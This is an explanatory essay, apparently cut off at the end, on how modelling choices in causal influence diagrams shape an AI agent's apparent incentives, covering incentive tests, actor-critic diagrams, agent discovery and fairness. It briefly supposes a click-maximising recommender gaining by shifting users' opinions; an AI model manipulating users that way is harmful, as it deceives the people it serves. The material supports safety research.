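# How modelling choices in causal influence diagrams decide an agent's apparent incentives

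## What an influence diagram says about an agent's incentives

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent an agent's choice, the agent's objective, and the other variables that affect the outcome. Its arrows represent causal influence or, where they point into the choice, information the agent has when it chooses. AI safety researchers use these graphs to work out what an agent would gain by learning or influencing something. For example, a system trained to maximise clicks on the posts it recommends might gain by shifting its users' opinions, which its designers would want to know before building it.

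The incentives an agent appears to have depend on how the modeller draws the diagram. Two people modelling the same system can choose different variables or leave out different arrows, and can then disagree about whether an incentive exists.

### From advising a person to predicting a machine

Influence diagrams were invented before they were applied to AI. In *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2005), the decision analysts Ronald Howard and James Matheson date the invention to the mid-1970s and recall that a single diagram replaced awkward work with decision trees. Their founding paper, reprinted in a journal as Howard and Matheson (2005), *Influence Diagrams*, presents the diagram as a description that a computer can process and that people with any degree of technical training can understand. The diagrams were meant to help analysts advise people facing hard choices. An analyst drew the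 problem and calculated which option had the highest expected utility.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) reversed this. It treats the decision-maker as a machine learning system that its developers have trained on some objective, and uses the diagram to predict what the system will do. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) says that to make such predictions, the analyst need not know how the agent works inside, but must assume that it is "smart enough" to do what helps it attain its goals.

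An influence diagram has to meet stricter requirements when it is used to analyse a trained system's incentives than when it is used to advise a person. A person can object that the diagram misdescribes the problem, but a trained system has no part in drawing it, so the graph is an outsider's hypothesis about the system. Every arrow in a CID also has to be causal, because questions about incentives concern changes anywhere in the graph. An ordinary influence diagram, which is enough for giving advice, fixes causal relations only between a decision and the variables downstream of it, as Carey (2024) explains in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*. According to the appendix *Influence Diagrams* in the *Handbook of Decision Analysis*, Howard came to prefer the word "relevance" to "influence", because an arrow between two uncertain events meant that knowing one bears on the other, not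 that one causes the other.

### The parts of a model

A CID has three types of node. Decision nodes represent the agent's choices, and utility nodes represent the quantities whose sum it maximises. The rest are chance nodes, which some papers call structure nodes. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, and the node at its tail is an observation. The arrows may not form a cycle.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) develops an example small enough to work through completely. A machine learning system recommends a calorie intake, and its objective is the user's fitness. The best intake depends on how physically active the user is, which the system cannot measure. It sees a step count from a fitness tracker and a noisy estimate of walking distance, which the tracker computes from the step count alone. The tracker's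 firmware affects how accurate the step count is. In the published example, calorie intake affects fitness directly. The graph below adds a body-weight node, which gives the system something to control on the way to its goal.

```
tracker firmware → step count ← physical activity → fitness
step count → estimated walking distance
calorie intake → body weight → fitness
information links: step count → calorie intake
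                   estimated walking distance → calorie intake
```

Calorie intake is the decision, fitness the utility, and the other five nodes are chance nodes.

The graph does not specify how strongly one variable depends on another, or whether the dependence is positive or negative. A structural causal influence model (SCIM) adds this information. It consists of the graph, a function for each non-decision variable that computes its value from its parents and its own random input, and a probability distribution over those random inputs, which are independent of one another. The agent supplies the function for the decision. This function is called its policy, and it gives a choice, possibly a random one, for every set of observations. An optimal policy is any policy that maximises expected total utility.

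To turn the tracker graph into a SCIM, suppose that physical activity is equally likely to be high or low, and that the firmware is equally likely to be new or old. The step count matches the true activity level 90% of the time with new firmware and 70% of the time with old. The walking-distance estimate agrees with the step count 90% of the time. A high calorie intake always produces a heavier body, and a low intake always produces a lighter one. Fitness is 1 if the body is heavier and activity is high, or if the body is lighter and activity is low, and 0 otherwise. The optimal policy is to recommend a high intake when the step count is high and a low intake when it is low. Its expected utility is 0.8, the average accuracy of the step count.

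Once the agent has a policy, every variable has a function, so the modeller can ask what would happen under an intervention. The intervention do(*X* = *x*) replaces the function for *X* with the constant *x* and leaves the other functions unchanged. A soft intervention replaces the function for *X* with another function of the same inputs.

*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends SCIMs of this kind with limits on the agent's options that depend on earlier variables, as when a consumer cannot spend more than their bank balance, and with root variables to which the modeller assigns no distribution. The incentive tests below apply to the plain SCIM with one decision. Everitt and colleagues consider that setting adequate for supervised learning, for contextual bandits (a learner that makes one choice per situation and sees its reward),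 and for the choice of a whole policy in a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent acting over many steps.

### Which observations are worth having

Three of the four tests depend on whether one variable carries information about another, given what the agent already knows. The rule for reading this off a graph is called d-separation. Two variables are d-separated if what the agent knows blocks every path between them, where a path can follow arrows in either direction. Three patterns determine whether a path is blocked, and the tracker graph contains all of them.

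In the chain physical activity → step count → estimated walking distance, the distance estimate provides information about physical activity, but it adds nothing once the step count is known.

A fork has a common cause in the middle, as in step count ← physical activity → fitness. The step count is informative about fitness because activity affects both. Someone who observed activity would learn nothing more about fitness from the step count, so here too observing the middle node blocks the path.

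A collider, by contrast, is a common effect of two variables, and it blocks the path between them unless it or something downstream of it is observed. In tracker firmware → step count ← physical activity, firmware and activity are independent if nothing is observed. Observing the step count opens the path. A low count might mean an idle user or a bad tracker, so once the count is known, information about the tracker is also evidence about the user's activity.

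A set of known variables d-separates two others if it blocks every path between them. The two are then independent, given that set, in every model that fits the graph.

An observation is nonrequisite if the decision and the other observations together d-separate it from every utility node downstream of the decision, and requisite otherwise. In the tracker graph, the step count is requisite because the fork through physical activity stays open. The walking-distance estimate is nonrequisite because observing the step count blocks the chain back through it, and conditioning on the decision blocks the path forward. Deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations gives the minimal reduction of the graph, which here removes only the link from estimated walking distance to calorie intake. Everitt and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal policy that uses only the remaining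 links, so we can ignore effects that would have to travel along a deleted link.

### Four incentives and their tests

A variable has positive **value of information** if the best attainable expected utility is higher when the agent observes it before deciding than when it does not. Carey illustrates this with a player who scores one point for calling a fair coin correctly. Seeing the coin first raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1, so its value of information is 0.5. The graphical test is whether the variable is a requisite observation once the graph has an information link from it to the decision. The test does not apply to anything downstream of the decision, since the added link would create a cycle. In the tracker graph, physical activity, step count and firmware pass, and the distance estimate fails. Firmware passes because of the collider. If the agent cannot observe a variable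 with positive value of information, such as physical activity, in practice it will often try to infer that variable from what it can observe.

A **response incentive** exists on a variable when, under every optimal policy, some intervention on the variable would change the decision in some circumstances while the policy stays fixed. The graphical test is whether the minimal reduction contains a directed path from the variable to the decision. Physical activity, firmware and step count have such a path. The distance estimate does not, because the reduction removes its only link to the decision, and neither does body weight, because it is downstream of the decision.

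A variable can have value of information without a response incentive, and the reverse. Everitt and colleagues describe a university's grade predictor in which race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of education, and education affects grades. If the predictor observes the high school, race has no value of information, because the school already provides any information about grades that race could. Yet race has a response incentive, because a change of race would change the school and so the prediction. If the predictor can't observe the school, race has value of information but no response incentive. The difference matters for fairness because a sensitive attribute has a response incentive exactly when every optimal policy would treat some person differently had that attribute been different.

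A variable has the third concept, **value of control**, if the agent's best attainable expected utility would rise if it could also choose the variable's function. The function must keep the same inputs, so the agent cannot give the variable information that does not reach it in the graph. The test is whether the minimal reduction has a directed path from the variable to a utility node. Everything in the tracker graph passes except the distance estimate. Physical activity affects fitness directly, while better firmware would help by making the step count more accurate.

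An agent can learn about a cause by observing its effects, but it can only exert control in the direction of the arrows. In an example from the 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues, dirty gym clothes are a sign of exercise, so observing them could improve the recommendation, but dirtying them by other means wouldn't make anyone fitter.

Value of control does not depend on whether the agent can influence the variable. Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would gain from control over its opponent's resignation, even if it had no way to cause it. An **instrumental control incentive** adds the condition that the agent's decision can affect utility through the variable. There is such an incentive on a variable *X* if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation that can arise and some alternative decision *d* for which expected utility would change if *X* took the value it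 would have had under *d*, while the agent's actual decision still affected everything else. An introductory post by Everitt, Fox and colleagues describes this using two copies of the decision, one acting on the world only through *X* and the other through every other route. The incentive is present if the first copy affects utility.

The test for an instrumental control incentive on *X* is the simplest of the four. There must be a directed path from the decision through *X* to a utility node. Fitness qualifies trivially because it is the end of the path, and body weight is the only chance node that qualifies. Suppose the step count is high and the system recommends a high intake, for an expected fitness of 0.8. If body weight alone took the value that a low intake would have given it, expected fitness would fall to 0.2. The definition requires only a difference in expected utility, not an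 improvement. Side effects, which are variables that the decision changes but that lead to no utility node, have no instrumental control incentive.

In earlier papers, "observation incentive" means positive value of information, "intervention incentive" means positive value of control, and "control incentive" means an instrumental control incentive.

### A graph that admits an incentive and a model that has one

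Each definition applies to a particular SCIM, with its functions and probabilities, whereas each test uses only the graph. A graph "admits" an incentive if at least one SCIM that fits the graph has it. Everitt and colleagues prove that all four tests are sound and complete for graphs with one decision. Soundness means that if a test rules out an incentive, no SCIM that fits the graph has it. Completeness means that if a test does not rule out an incentive, the graph admits it, so no sound test based only on the graph could rule out more.

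The table lists the verdicts for the tracker graph alongside the gains in expected utility under the illustrative numbers. "Yes" means the graph admits the incentive.

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical activity | yes; gain 0.20 | yes | yes; gain 0.20 | no |
| Tracker firmware | yes; gain 0 | yes | yes; gain 0.10 | no |
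| Step count | yes; gain 0.06 | yes | yes; gain 0.20 | no |
| Estimated walking distance | no | no | no | no |
| Body weight | does not apply | no | yes; gain 0 | yes |
| Fitness | does not apply | does not apply | yes; gain 0.20 | yes |

The system gains only 0.06 from observing the step count because it could instead use the distance estimate, which matches true activity 74% of the time.

The graph allows two incentives that this model lacks. One concerns the firmware version. Information about the version has no value here, because the step count is right more often than not under either version and the system should follow it in both cases. Suppose instead that the old firmware were right only 40% of the time. A system without this information would still follow the step count, for an expected utility of 0.65. A system with it would do the opposite of what the step count indicated whenever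 the firmware was old, for an expected utility of 0.75. The value of information would rise from 0 to 0.10 with no change to the graph.

The model has an instrumental control incentive on body weight, even though control over body weight has no value. The recommendation already determines body weight completely, so being able to change the rule linking the two would not raise expected utility. If weight followed the recommendation only 90% of the time, expected utility would be 0.74, and being able to make it always follow would add 0.06. Everitt and colleagues call the instrumental control incentive a refinement of value of control. This is true of graphs, because any graph that admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable also admits value of control on it, but a single model can have the first without the second.

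A graph alone can rule out an incentive, but it cannot establish that one is present or how strong it is.

### What the modeller decides before any test can run

PyCID, an open-source Python library, automates analysis of these diagrams. The work of drawing one remains, and it comes down to a series of choices:

- which variables to include, and how finely to divide them. Body weight has an incentive on it in the tracker graph only because someone gave it a node;
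- which nodes count as the agent's decisions, and which as its utilities;
- which arrows to draw between them, including what the agent knows when it chooses;
- what exactly the agent optimises when its choices and rewards stretch over time, and by whose standard it scores a later outcome;
- whether other parts of the system, such as the user or a second learning algorithm, stay as they are when the agent's policy changes or adapt to it;
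- how to represent a predictor that anticipates the agent's choice, or a copy of the agent that makes the same choice elsewhere;
- which functions and probabilities to attach, if the question is whether an incentive is present and how much it is worth.

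## Choosing the variables and saying which are decisions and goals

A modeller cannot find an incentive on a variable that is missing from the diagram. Leaving a variable out can also change the roles of those that remain, because whether a node counts as a decision, a goal or neither depends on what else the diagram contains. The four incentive tests rely on existing labels for decisions and utilities, so they cannot catch a wrong label and can give a wrong result because of it.

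### An actor and its critic

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes an actor-critic system for which a plausible diagram leads to the wrong conclusion. This common reinforcement learning design splits the learner into a critic, which predicts how much reward each available action will bring, and an actor, which chooses an action.

In the simplest version the system acts once. The critic's output *Q* is a list of predicted rewards, one per action. The actor's action *A* leads to a state *S*, which determines the reward *R*. *Y* is the entry in the critic's list for the action that the actor took. Training adjusts the actor to make *Y* high, and it adjusts the critic to make the prediction accurate, which means maximising *W* = −(*R* − *Y*)². Here are three diagrams of the system:

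```
(1) Two agents
    A → S → R → W
    Q → Y → W
    A → Y
    decisions: A (actor), Q (critic)
    utilities: Y (actor), W (critic)

(2) One agent, with the actor as a chance node
    the same arrows as in (1)
    decision: Q        utility: W

(3) One agent, with fewer variables
    A → S → R
    decision: A        utility: R
```

In this model, the actor doesn't receive the critic's predictions before each choice, so diagrams (1) and (2) have no arrow from *Q* to *A*. The actor follows the critic because training has fitted its policy to those predictions.

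The test for an instrumental control incentive checks whether a variable lies on a directed path from the decision to a utility node. In diagram (2) the only such path is *Q* → *Y* → *W*. The state and the reward lie on the other path into *W*, which starts at *A*. Since *A* is not a decision in this diagram, the test shows no incentive to influence either of them. In diagram (3) both lie on the path *A* → *S* → *R*, so the test shows an incentive to influence each.

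Kenton and colleagues report that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised diagram (2) in 2019 as a reason to doubt incentive analysis in general. An actor-critic system does try to reach states that bring high reward, but the diagram implies that it doesn't, even though it looks like a reasonable description of the system.

An example with two actions shows the error. Suppose going left brings a reward of 1 and going right brings 0, and the actor tries both often enough in training for the critic to learn about each. Then someone swaps the rewards.

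| Situation | Reward for left, right | Critic's predictions | Usual action | Reward earned | *W* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original rewards | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | left | 1 | 0 |
| Rewards swapped, no retraining | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | left | 0 | −1 |
| Rewards swapped, both parts retrained | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | right | 1 | 0 |
| Rewards swapped, only the critic retrained | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | left | 0 | 0 |

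In a real actor-critic system, the action follows the reward after retraining, as in the third row. Diagram (2) describes the fourth row, where the actor's behaviour is a fixed part of the critic's environment. In that row the critic has a perfect score even though the system receives no reward, so the critic has no incentive to bring about one state rather than another.

Kenton and colleagues reply to Christiano that diagram (1) is correct and diagram (2) mislabels the actor. But the tests in the previous section apply only to a single decision, so they can't be applied to diagram (1). An incentive concept for several agents would have to capture the joint influence of the actor and the critic. Diagram (3) is a coarse-graining, meaning that it describes the same system with fewer, broader variables. Kenton and colleagues consider it accurate too, and it gives the expected answer, so here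 a modeller learns more from the coarser of the two correct diagrams. Diagrams (1) and (2) have identical arrows, so the modeller can tell which is right only by asking how the actor would behave after retraining.

### A node for every mechanism

A mechanised causal graph contains the ordinary variables, which Kenton and colleagues call object-level variables, and a mechanism node for each one. A variable's mechanism is the rule or distribution by which it depends on its parents. For a decision, the mechanism is the decision rule. Each mechanism has an arrow to its own variable, and mechanisms can also have arrows to one another. Arrows between mechanisms may form cycles, but arrows between object-level variables may not.

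Causal modellers usually assume that mechanisms are independent. The way temperature depends on altitude, for example, is the same in a mountainous country as in a flat one. Agents violate this assumption, because an agent's decision rule depends on how the world responds to its decisions. Kenton and colleagues therefore propose defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

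The extra nodes separate two kinds of intervention. If an experimenter changes an object-level variable, the agent has already settled on its policy and cannot adapt. If the experimenter changes a mechanism, the agent learns of the change first and can choose a new policy. For a learner that faces the same situation many times, a mechanism intervention lasts through every round, while an object-level intervention is an unexpected change in one round after learning has finished.

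### Finding the decisions and goals of a mouse

Kenton and colleagues infer from the graph which nodes are decisions and which are utilities, instead of assuming it. Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (*D*). The floor is icy, so its new position (*X*) matches its choice with probability *p* = 0.75, and otherwise the mouse slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. *U* is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if not.

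```
object level:   D → X → U
mechanisms:     decision rule → D
                iciness (p) → X
                cheese distribution (q) → U
between them:   iciness → decision rule
                cheese distribution → decision rule   (terminal)
```

If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which is 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70. If it goes left, the probability is 0.30, so it goes right. An experimenter who did not know the mouse was an agent could find out as follows.

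1. Find the arrows. For each pair of nodes, the experimenter holds all the others fixed, changes one of the pair and watches the other. Changing *D* while holding *X* fixed has no effect on *U*, so there is no arrow from *D* to *U*. Lowering *q* from 0.9 to 0.1 cuts the value of going right to 0.30, and a mouse that knows this goes left instead. This gives an arrow from the cheese distribution to the decision rule. Lowering *p* to 0.25 also makes the mouse switch, which gives an arrow from iciness.
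2. Check whether the mouse values a variable for its own sake. The experimenter cuts the variable off from everything it affects and sees whether the mouse still responds to its mechanism. Setting *q* to 0.5 cuts position off from cheese, since the mouse then finds cheese half the time wherever it ends up. It stops responding to the ice, so it valued its position only as a means. *U* affects nothing else in the graph, so there is nothing to cut, and the arrow from the cheese distribution passes.
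3. Check whether the mouse adapts because of what its decision brings about. Setting *p* to 0.5 cuts the decision off from position. The mouse now has no influence over where it lands, and it stops responding to the cheese distribution, so the arrow passes again. An arrow that passes both checks is a terminal arrow.
4. Label the nodes. A variable is a decision if its mechanism has an incoming terminal arrow and a utility if its mechanism has an outgoing one. All other variables are chance nodes. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

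The result is that *D* is a decision, *U* is a utility and *X* is a chance node.

For the actor-critic system, the same procedure produces diagram (1). A change in how states follow from actions alters the critic's best predictions. It affects the actor's best rule only through the critic's rule, because *Y* does not depend on the state. One terminal arrow runs from the mechanism of *Y* to the actor's decision rule, and another runs from the mechanism of *W* to the critic's. The system therefore has two agents, the actor and the critic.

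### Assumptions, and a human who merges with a robot

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the true graph under five assumptions:

- every agent responds optimally to every mechanism intervention, in every situation it might face;
- an agent chooses between equally good decision rules by a fixed order of preference, so that it never switches without a reason;
- only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows;
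- the experimenter can impose any deterministic rule linking a variable to its parents;
- each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to one agent, and contains at least one of each.

With weaker assumptions the procedure can still find every decision, though it may also label other nodes as decisions.

Kenton and colleagues consider the last assumption restrictive and the others more benign. But the first is also demanding for trained systems, because retraining after a change may settle on a poor policy or on the old one. An experimenter who saw no adaptation would then conclude that there was no agent. Measuring a mechanism exactly would also take infinitely many repetitions.

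The last assumption fails for assistance games, which model a robot helping a human whose preferences it cannot observe. The human, who knows the preferences, makes two choices, and the robot sees these and makes two of its own. Both have the same utility. The first stage of the procedure produces a mechanised graph that Kenton and colleagues believe is correct, but the labelling stage then assigns all four decisions to a single agent, because terminal arrows connect them all to the shared utility. This is a serious problem for safety analysis, because an analyst would want to know whether the robot gains by influencing the human, and the merged diagram treats the human's choices as the agent's own. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a future version might distinguish the human from the robot by what each remembers and observes.

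The procedure also fails when there are two agents, the first agent's decision affects the second agent's utility but not its own, and the second agent's decision affects the first agent's utility. The first agent's decision rule can still influence its own utility by changing how the second agent behaves. The assumptions rule out such strategies, and the procedure labels the first agent's decision and utility as chance nodes.

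### The same node as a means, a decision or a goal

In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, a blog post announcing the work, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) present it as an extra layer of assurance against modelling mistakes. That assurance covers the arrows and labels for a given set of variables, but the modeller still has to choose the set, and the labels depend on that choice.

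*Discovering Agents* illustrates this with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's readings are correct or not. Three modellers who include different variables get different labels:

| Variables in the graph | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | blueprint | correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | thermometer | correctness |
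| Blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

If a modeller omits a decision, the procedure labels that decision's effects as decisions, and if a modeller omits a utility, it labels that utility's causes as utilities. The three results are consistent because "the mechanism of the thermometer" means something different in each graph. When the graph includes the blueprint, the mechanism is the way the factory turns blueprints into thermometers, which does not respond to how people measure temperature. When the graph leaves the blueprint out, the mechanism is the overall distribution of thermometers produced, which does respond, because designers would draw different blueprints if people measured temperature differently.

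Similarly, in the fitness-tracker example, if a modeller left fitness out of the graph, the procedure would label body weight as a utility. The system would behave the same, but an analyst would report that it pursues weight as an end.

Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on whether the modeller includes the process that created it. If an engineer alters a heater so that it cools the room, the attached thermostat will carry on as before, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Likewise, a reinforcement learning policy is usually not an agent by this definition once training has ended, because nothing updates it when the effects of its actions change. The training process that produced it is an agent, since training in a different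 environment would have produced a different policy. Kenton and colleagues think the search for goal-directed behaviour should often include the creation process, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it.

It is harder to decide whether a language model counts as an agent if its weights stay fixed but it changes its actions when its context shows that the rules of its environment have changed. One modeller could treat the whole mapping from contexts to actions as a single policy that never adapts, and conclude that the model is not an agent. Another could treat the reasoning inside each context as the process that sets the policy, and conclude that the model is an agent.

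Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every attribution of agency depends on choices like these. They define an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Each condition requires a prior commitment. The boundary of a learning system that uses a neural network could enclose the whole network or only its last few layers. Whether the system originates its actions depends on the causal variables in the model, a point they take from the journal version of *Discovering Agents*. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has a goal if "set the temperature to 20 degrees" counts as one. A policy that responds differently to different inputs can be seen as adaptive or as a fixed function. They describe the argument as philosophical and leave a proof and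 a formal definition of a frame to later work. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, but also raise the possibility of choosing frames by how well they predict or explain.

### Who separates mechanisms from ordinary variables?

Even after choosing the variables, an analyst has to say which are mechanisms. Ryan Carey, a co-author of *Agent Incentives*, raised this problem in a comment on zac_kenton's *Discovering Agents* (2022), the forum post that introduced the paper. He accepted that the paper's definition of agents works once a model's variables are neatly divided, but pointed out that physical systems do not come divided. An analyst would have to know what counts as a policy, and which of its causes count as representing the policy's influence on the world. Carey doubted that there are objectively right answers to questions such as whether a spinal reflex is a policy, or whether a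 fighting ant's decision comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He concluded that the definition does more to show how hard agents are to identify than to provide a way to identify them.

Tom Everitt, an author of both papers, agreed that the formalism relies on the division. Everitt replied that evolution in another environment would have given people other reflexes. On this view, evolution made the decision behind a spinal reflex, much as designers made the decision behind a thermostat. Everitt hoped to distinguish these cases from "proper agents" like humans, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

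Everitt pointed to an appendix that derives the division itself from repetition. A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. Its policy in the second round depends on the option and reward in the first. If the modeller removes the first round's option and reward from the graph, a direct arrow remains from the mechanism that generates rewards to the second-round policy. Merging the mechanisms of the two rounds then gives a mechanised graph in which the choice of option is a decision and the reward is a utility. This works well for a learner that meets the same situation repeatedly and updates only between rounds. It is less helpful for an ant, or for a system that learns during a task, because the modeller must still decide where one round ends.

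*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) makes a sharper version of the objection. Two of its authors, MacDermott and Everitt, also worked on *Discovering Agents* (2022). In the example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and moves towards it. The cheese's location affects both the mouse's movement and whether it gets the cheese. A modeller can represent this causal structure with or without mechanism nodes. The procedure in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent only in the version with mechanism nodes, although the two models are essentially the same.

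To avoid the arbitrary division, MacDermott and colleagues do without mechanism nodes. They take an ordinary causal graph and measure how well the hypothesis that a variable is optimising some utility function predicts its behaviour. The score is still highly sensitive to the choice of variables. Any deterministic policy scores as perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, and a system can score low because the graph omits the variable it was aiming at. They therefore treat the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that a particular set of variables provides, and warn that weak evidence does not show its absence. They also concede that the older approach has an advantage, because studying behaviour under interventions may distinguish a system's true goals from ones that merely fit its behaviour in familiar conditions.

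In the forum discussion, Everitt defended the work more broadly, arguing that it is mainly valuable for clarifying concepts and that it hardly matters whether anyone can run the algorithms in practice. On this view, the procedure is a disciplined thought experiment that a modeller can use to work out what to ask about the actor in diagram (2). The quality of the answer depends on how well the modeller understands the system.

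### What makes a good set of variables

Kenton and colleagues advise that each variable should represent something that matters, either as a means of influence or as an end. The modeller should be able to say exactly how to measure and intervene on both the variable and its mechanism. A variable's values should cover every possibility without overlapping, and no value of one variable should logically rule out a value of another.

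They also advise making clear whether each variable is object-level or a mechanism. An earlier diagram by Langlois and Everitt, of an agent whose actions a human can override, showed the policy as an ordinary decision node with an arrow into it from the override, so a reader could conclude that the agent sees the override before it acts. In the mechanised graph, the arrow runs from the mechanism of the override to the agent's decision rule, which means only that training takes the possibility of an override into account.

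Decision analysts have a similar rule about measurement, Ronald Howard's clarity test. The analyst imagines a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the past and future but exercises no judgement. A variable passes if the clairvoyant could give its value without asking what the analyst meant. "User satisfaction" fails, but "number of posts the user shares in the next seven days" comes close to passing once the analyst defines sharing.

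The variables in a causal diagram must also have well-defined interventions. The online essay *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* gives the example of total cholesterol, which combines two types, LDL and HDL. A laboratory can measure it, so it passes the clarity test. But "set total cholesterol to this level" is not a single intervention, because different mixtures of LDL and HDL can give the same total and have different effects on heart disease. Body weight in the tracker graph has the same problem, since a person can become heavier by gaining muscle or fat. Instrumental control incentives and value of control both concern what would happen if a variable behaved differently, so a conclusion about a variable like this may depend on how the modeller imagined changing it.

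The rule about logical independence comes from Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, who study how to judge whether one event caused another. In their example, one variable records whether Martha says "hello" and another records whether she says it loudly. An experimenter cannot set the first to "no" and the second to "yes", so the model allows an intervention that makes no sense. They also show that the right set of values for a variable depends on the other variables in the model. To model whether a stuck door opens, the modeller need only record whether someone gives it a solid push. If the model also includes an alarm that goes off at any push, the modeller needs a third value for a gentle push.

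Halpern and Hitchcock hold that the choice of variables is partly subjective but the equations are not, because once a modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines how they respond to interventions. This limits what follows from frame-dependence, since each of the three thermometer modellers can run experiments and be right or wrong about the results. But they cannot show from the facts alone that their variables were the right ones. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) adds that a story does not settle which variables should represent it, and describes the choice as a powerful modelling tool that people can abuse.

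One way to defend a choice of variables is to add more and check whether the verdict changes. In an example that Halpern and Hitchcock discuss, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. In a model with one variable for each throw and one for the bottle, both throws count as causes. Adding variables for whose rock hit the bottle leaves only Suzy's throw as a cause. If further additions don't change the verdict, that is a strong reason to accept the model, but if it keeps changing, a critic has good grounds to reject the model. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that adding a variable in the middle of an existing path doesn't change the verdict, and that the changes come from variables that create new paths.

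Leonard Savage, the founder of Bayesian decision theory, had a related worry about expected utility theory. He meant it for "small worlds", simplified descriptions of a problem that ignore many distinctions between possible situations. *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) reports that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory anywhere else. An influence diagram is a small world in this sense, and the actor-critic system shows what can go wrong when a modeller enlarges one. Adding the critic to diagram (3) while treating the actor as a chance node reverses the conclusions about the state and the reward.

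Nobody has established in general which conclusions still hold after such changes. In the forum discussion, zac_kenton expected, without results to confirm it, that coarse-graining would usually preserve whether a system contains any agent, but not how many agents it contains or which variables are their decisions and utilities.

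## Drawing arrows and leaving them out

An arrow between two variables in a CID means only that the first may affect the second, because the functions the modeller attaches later need not make the second depend on the first. A missing arrow means that the first variable has no direct effect on the second in any model that fits the graph, which is a stronger claim. Adding an arrow from one chance variable to another opens paths without blocking any, so the incentive tests would rule out almost nothing if a modeller drew every conceivable arrow. Any finding that an agent lacks an incentive therefore depends on arrows the modeller left out.

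Drawing too many arrows leads to false alarms. Everitt and colleagues (2019) cite Christopher Meek's proof that variables with an open path between them are dependent under almost all probability distributions. They expect a similar result to hold for incentives, but that looks too optimistic for value of information. The tracker firmware in the earlier example has no value of information as long as the step count is right more than half the time under both versions, and a wide range of models meet that condition.

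### Gender and race in the grade predictor

The earlier example of a university's grade predictor, from *Agent Incentives*, shows how much can depend on one arrow. Its full graph also includes the student's gender:

```
race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
predicted grade → accuracy
information links: high school → predicted grade
                   gender → predicted grade
```

The predicted grade is the decision and accuracy is the utility. The diagram has no arrow from gender to grade because Everitt and colleagues assume that gender has no effect on performance in this imaginary cohort.

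Gender is a nonrequisite observation. One path from gender to accuracy runs through the predicted grade, which is the decision, so conditioning on the decision blocks it. Another path runs from gender to the predicted grade, back to the high school, and through education to accuracy. The predicted grade is a collider on this path, so conditioning on it opens the path there, but observing the high school blocks it. The minimal reduction therefore removes the link from gender to predicted grade, and gender has neither value of information nor a response incentive.

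The high school is requisite because its path through education to accuracy stays open. The reduced graph therefore keeps the directed path race → high school → predicted grade, so race can have a response incentive even though it has no value of information.

These results bear on counterfactual fairness, a criterion from Kusner and colleagues. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person's race or gender been different. It can be unfair only with respect to attributes upstream of it, which here include both race and gender. The graph admits a response incentive on race but not on gender. In some models that fit the graph, every optimal predictor is therefore unfair with respect to race, but every model that fits the graph has at least one optimal predictor that is fair with respect to gender.

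Adding an arrow from gender to grade creates the open path gender → grade → accuracy, so gender becomes requisite and its information link remains after the reduction. The graph now admits both value of information and a response incentive on gender, while the results for race stay the same.

Suppose that the utility is minus the squared error of the prediction. Suppose also that the two genders are equally common and independent of the other inputs, and that their average grades differ by 2 points at every school. If the average at one school is 70, one gender averages 71 and the other 69. A predictor that can't observe gender does best to predict 70, which is 1 point off each group's average. Observing gender removes this error and raises expected utility by 1² = 1. For a gap of *g* points, the gain is *g*²/4, so if there is no gap, the best predictor doesn't use gender.

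Everitt and colleagues point out that causal relationships often follow from the design of an agent and its objective. The arrows into accuracy do, because the developers wrote the scoring rule. The arrow from gender to grade depends on whether the students' gender affects their grades, so the modeller needs evidence about the students to leave it out, and has to ask how strong an effect would matter.

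The arrow a modeller draws or leaves out can also lead into the objective. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues discuss admissions at Berkeley, where men had a higher admission rate because women applied to more competitive departments. They imagine two universities that both take an applicant's choice of department into account. One wants the right number of students in each department, while the other wants to skew the gender balance and uses department choice as a proxy. Gender affects admission through department choice at both, but only the second university's objective depends on gender, so only the second may gain by inferring it. An outsider may not know which objective a university has, whereas developers know what they train a system to maximise.

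### Hiding the high school

Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the predictor's access to the high school. Race then loses its response incentive but gains value of information, as in the earlier comparison.

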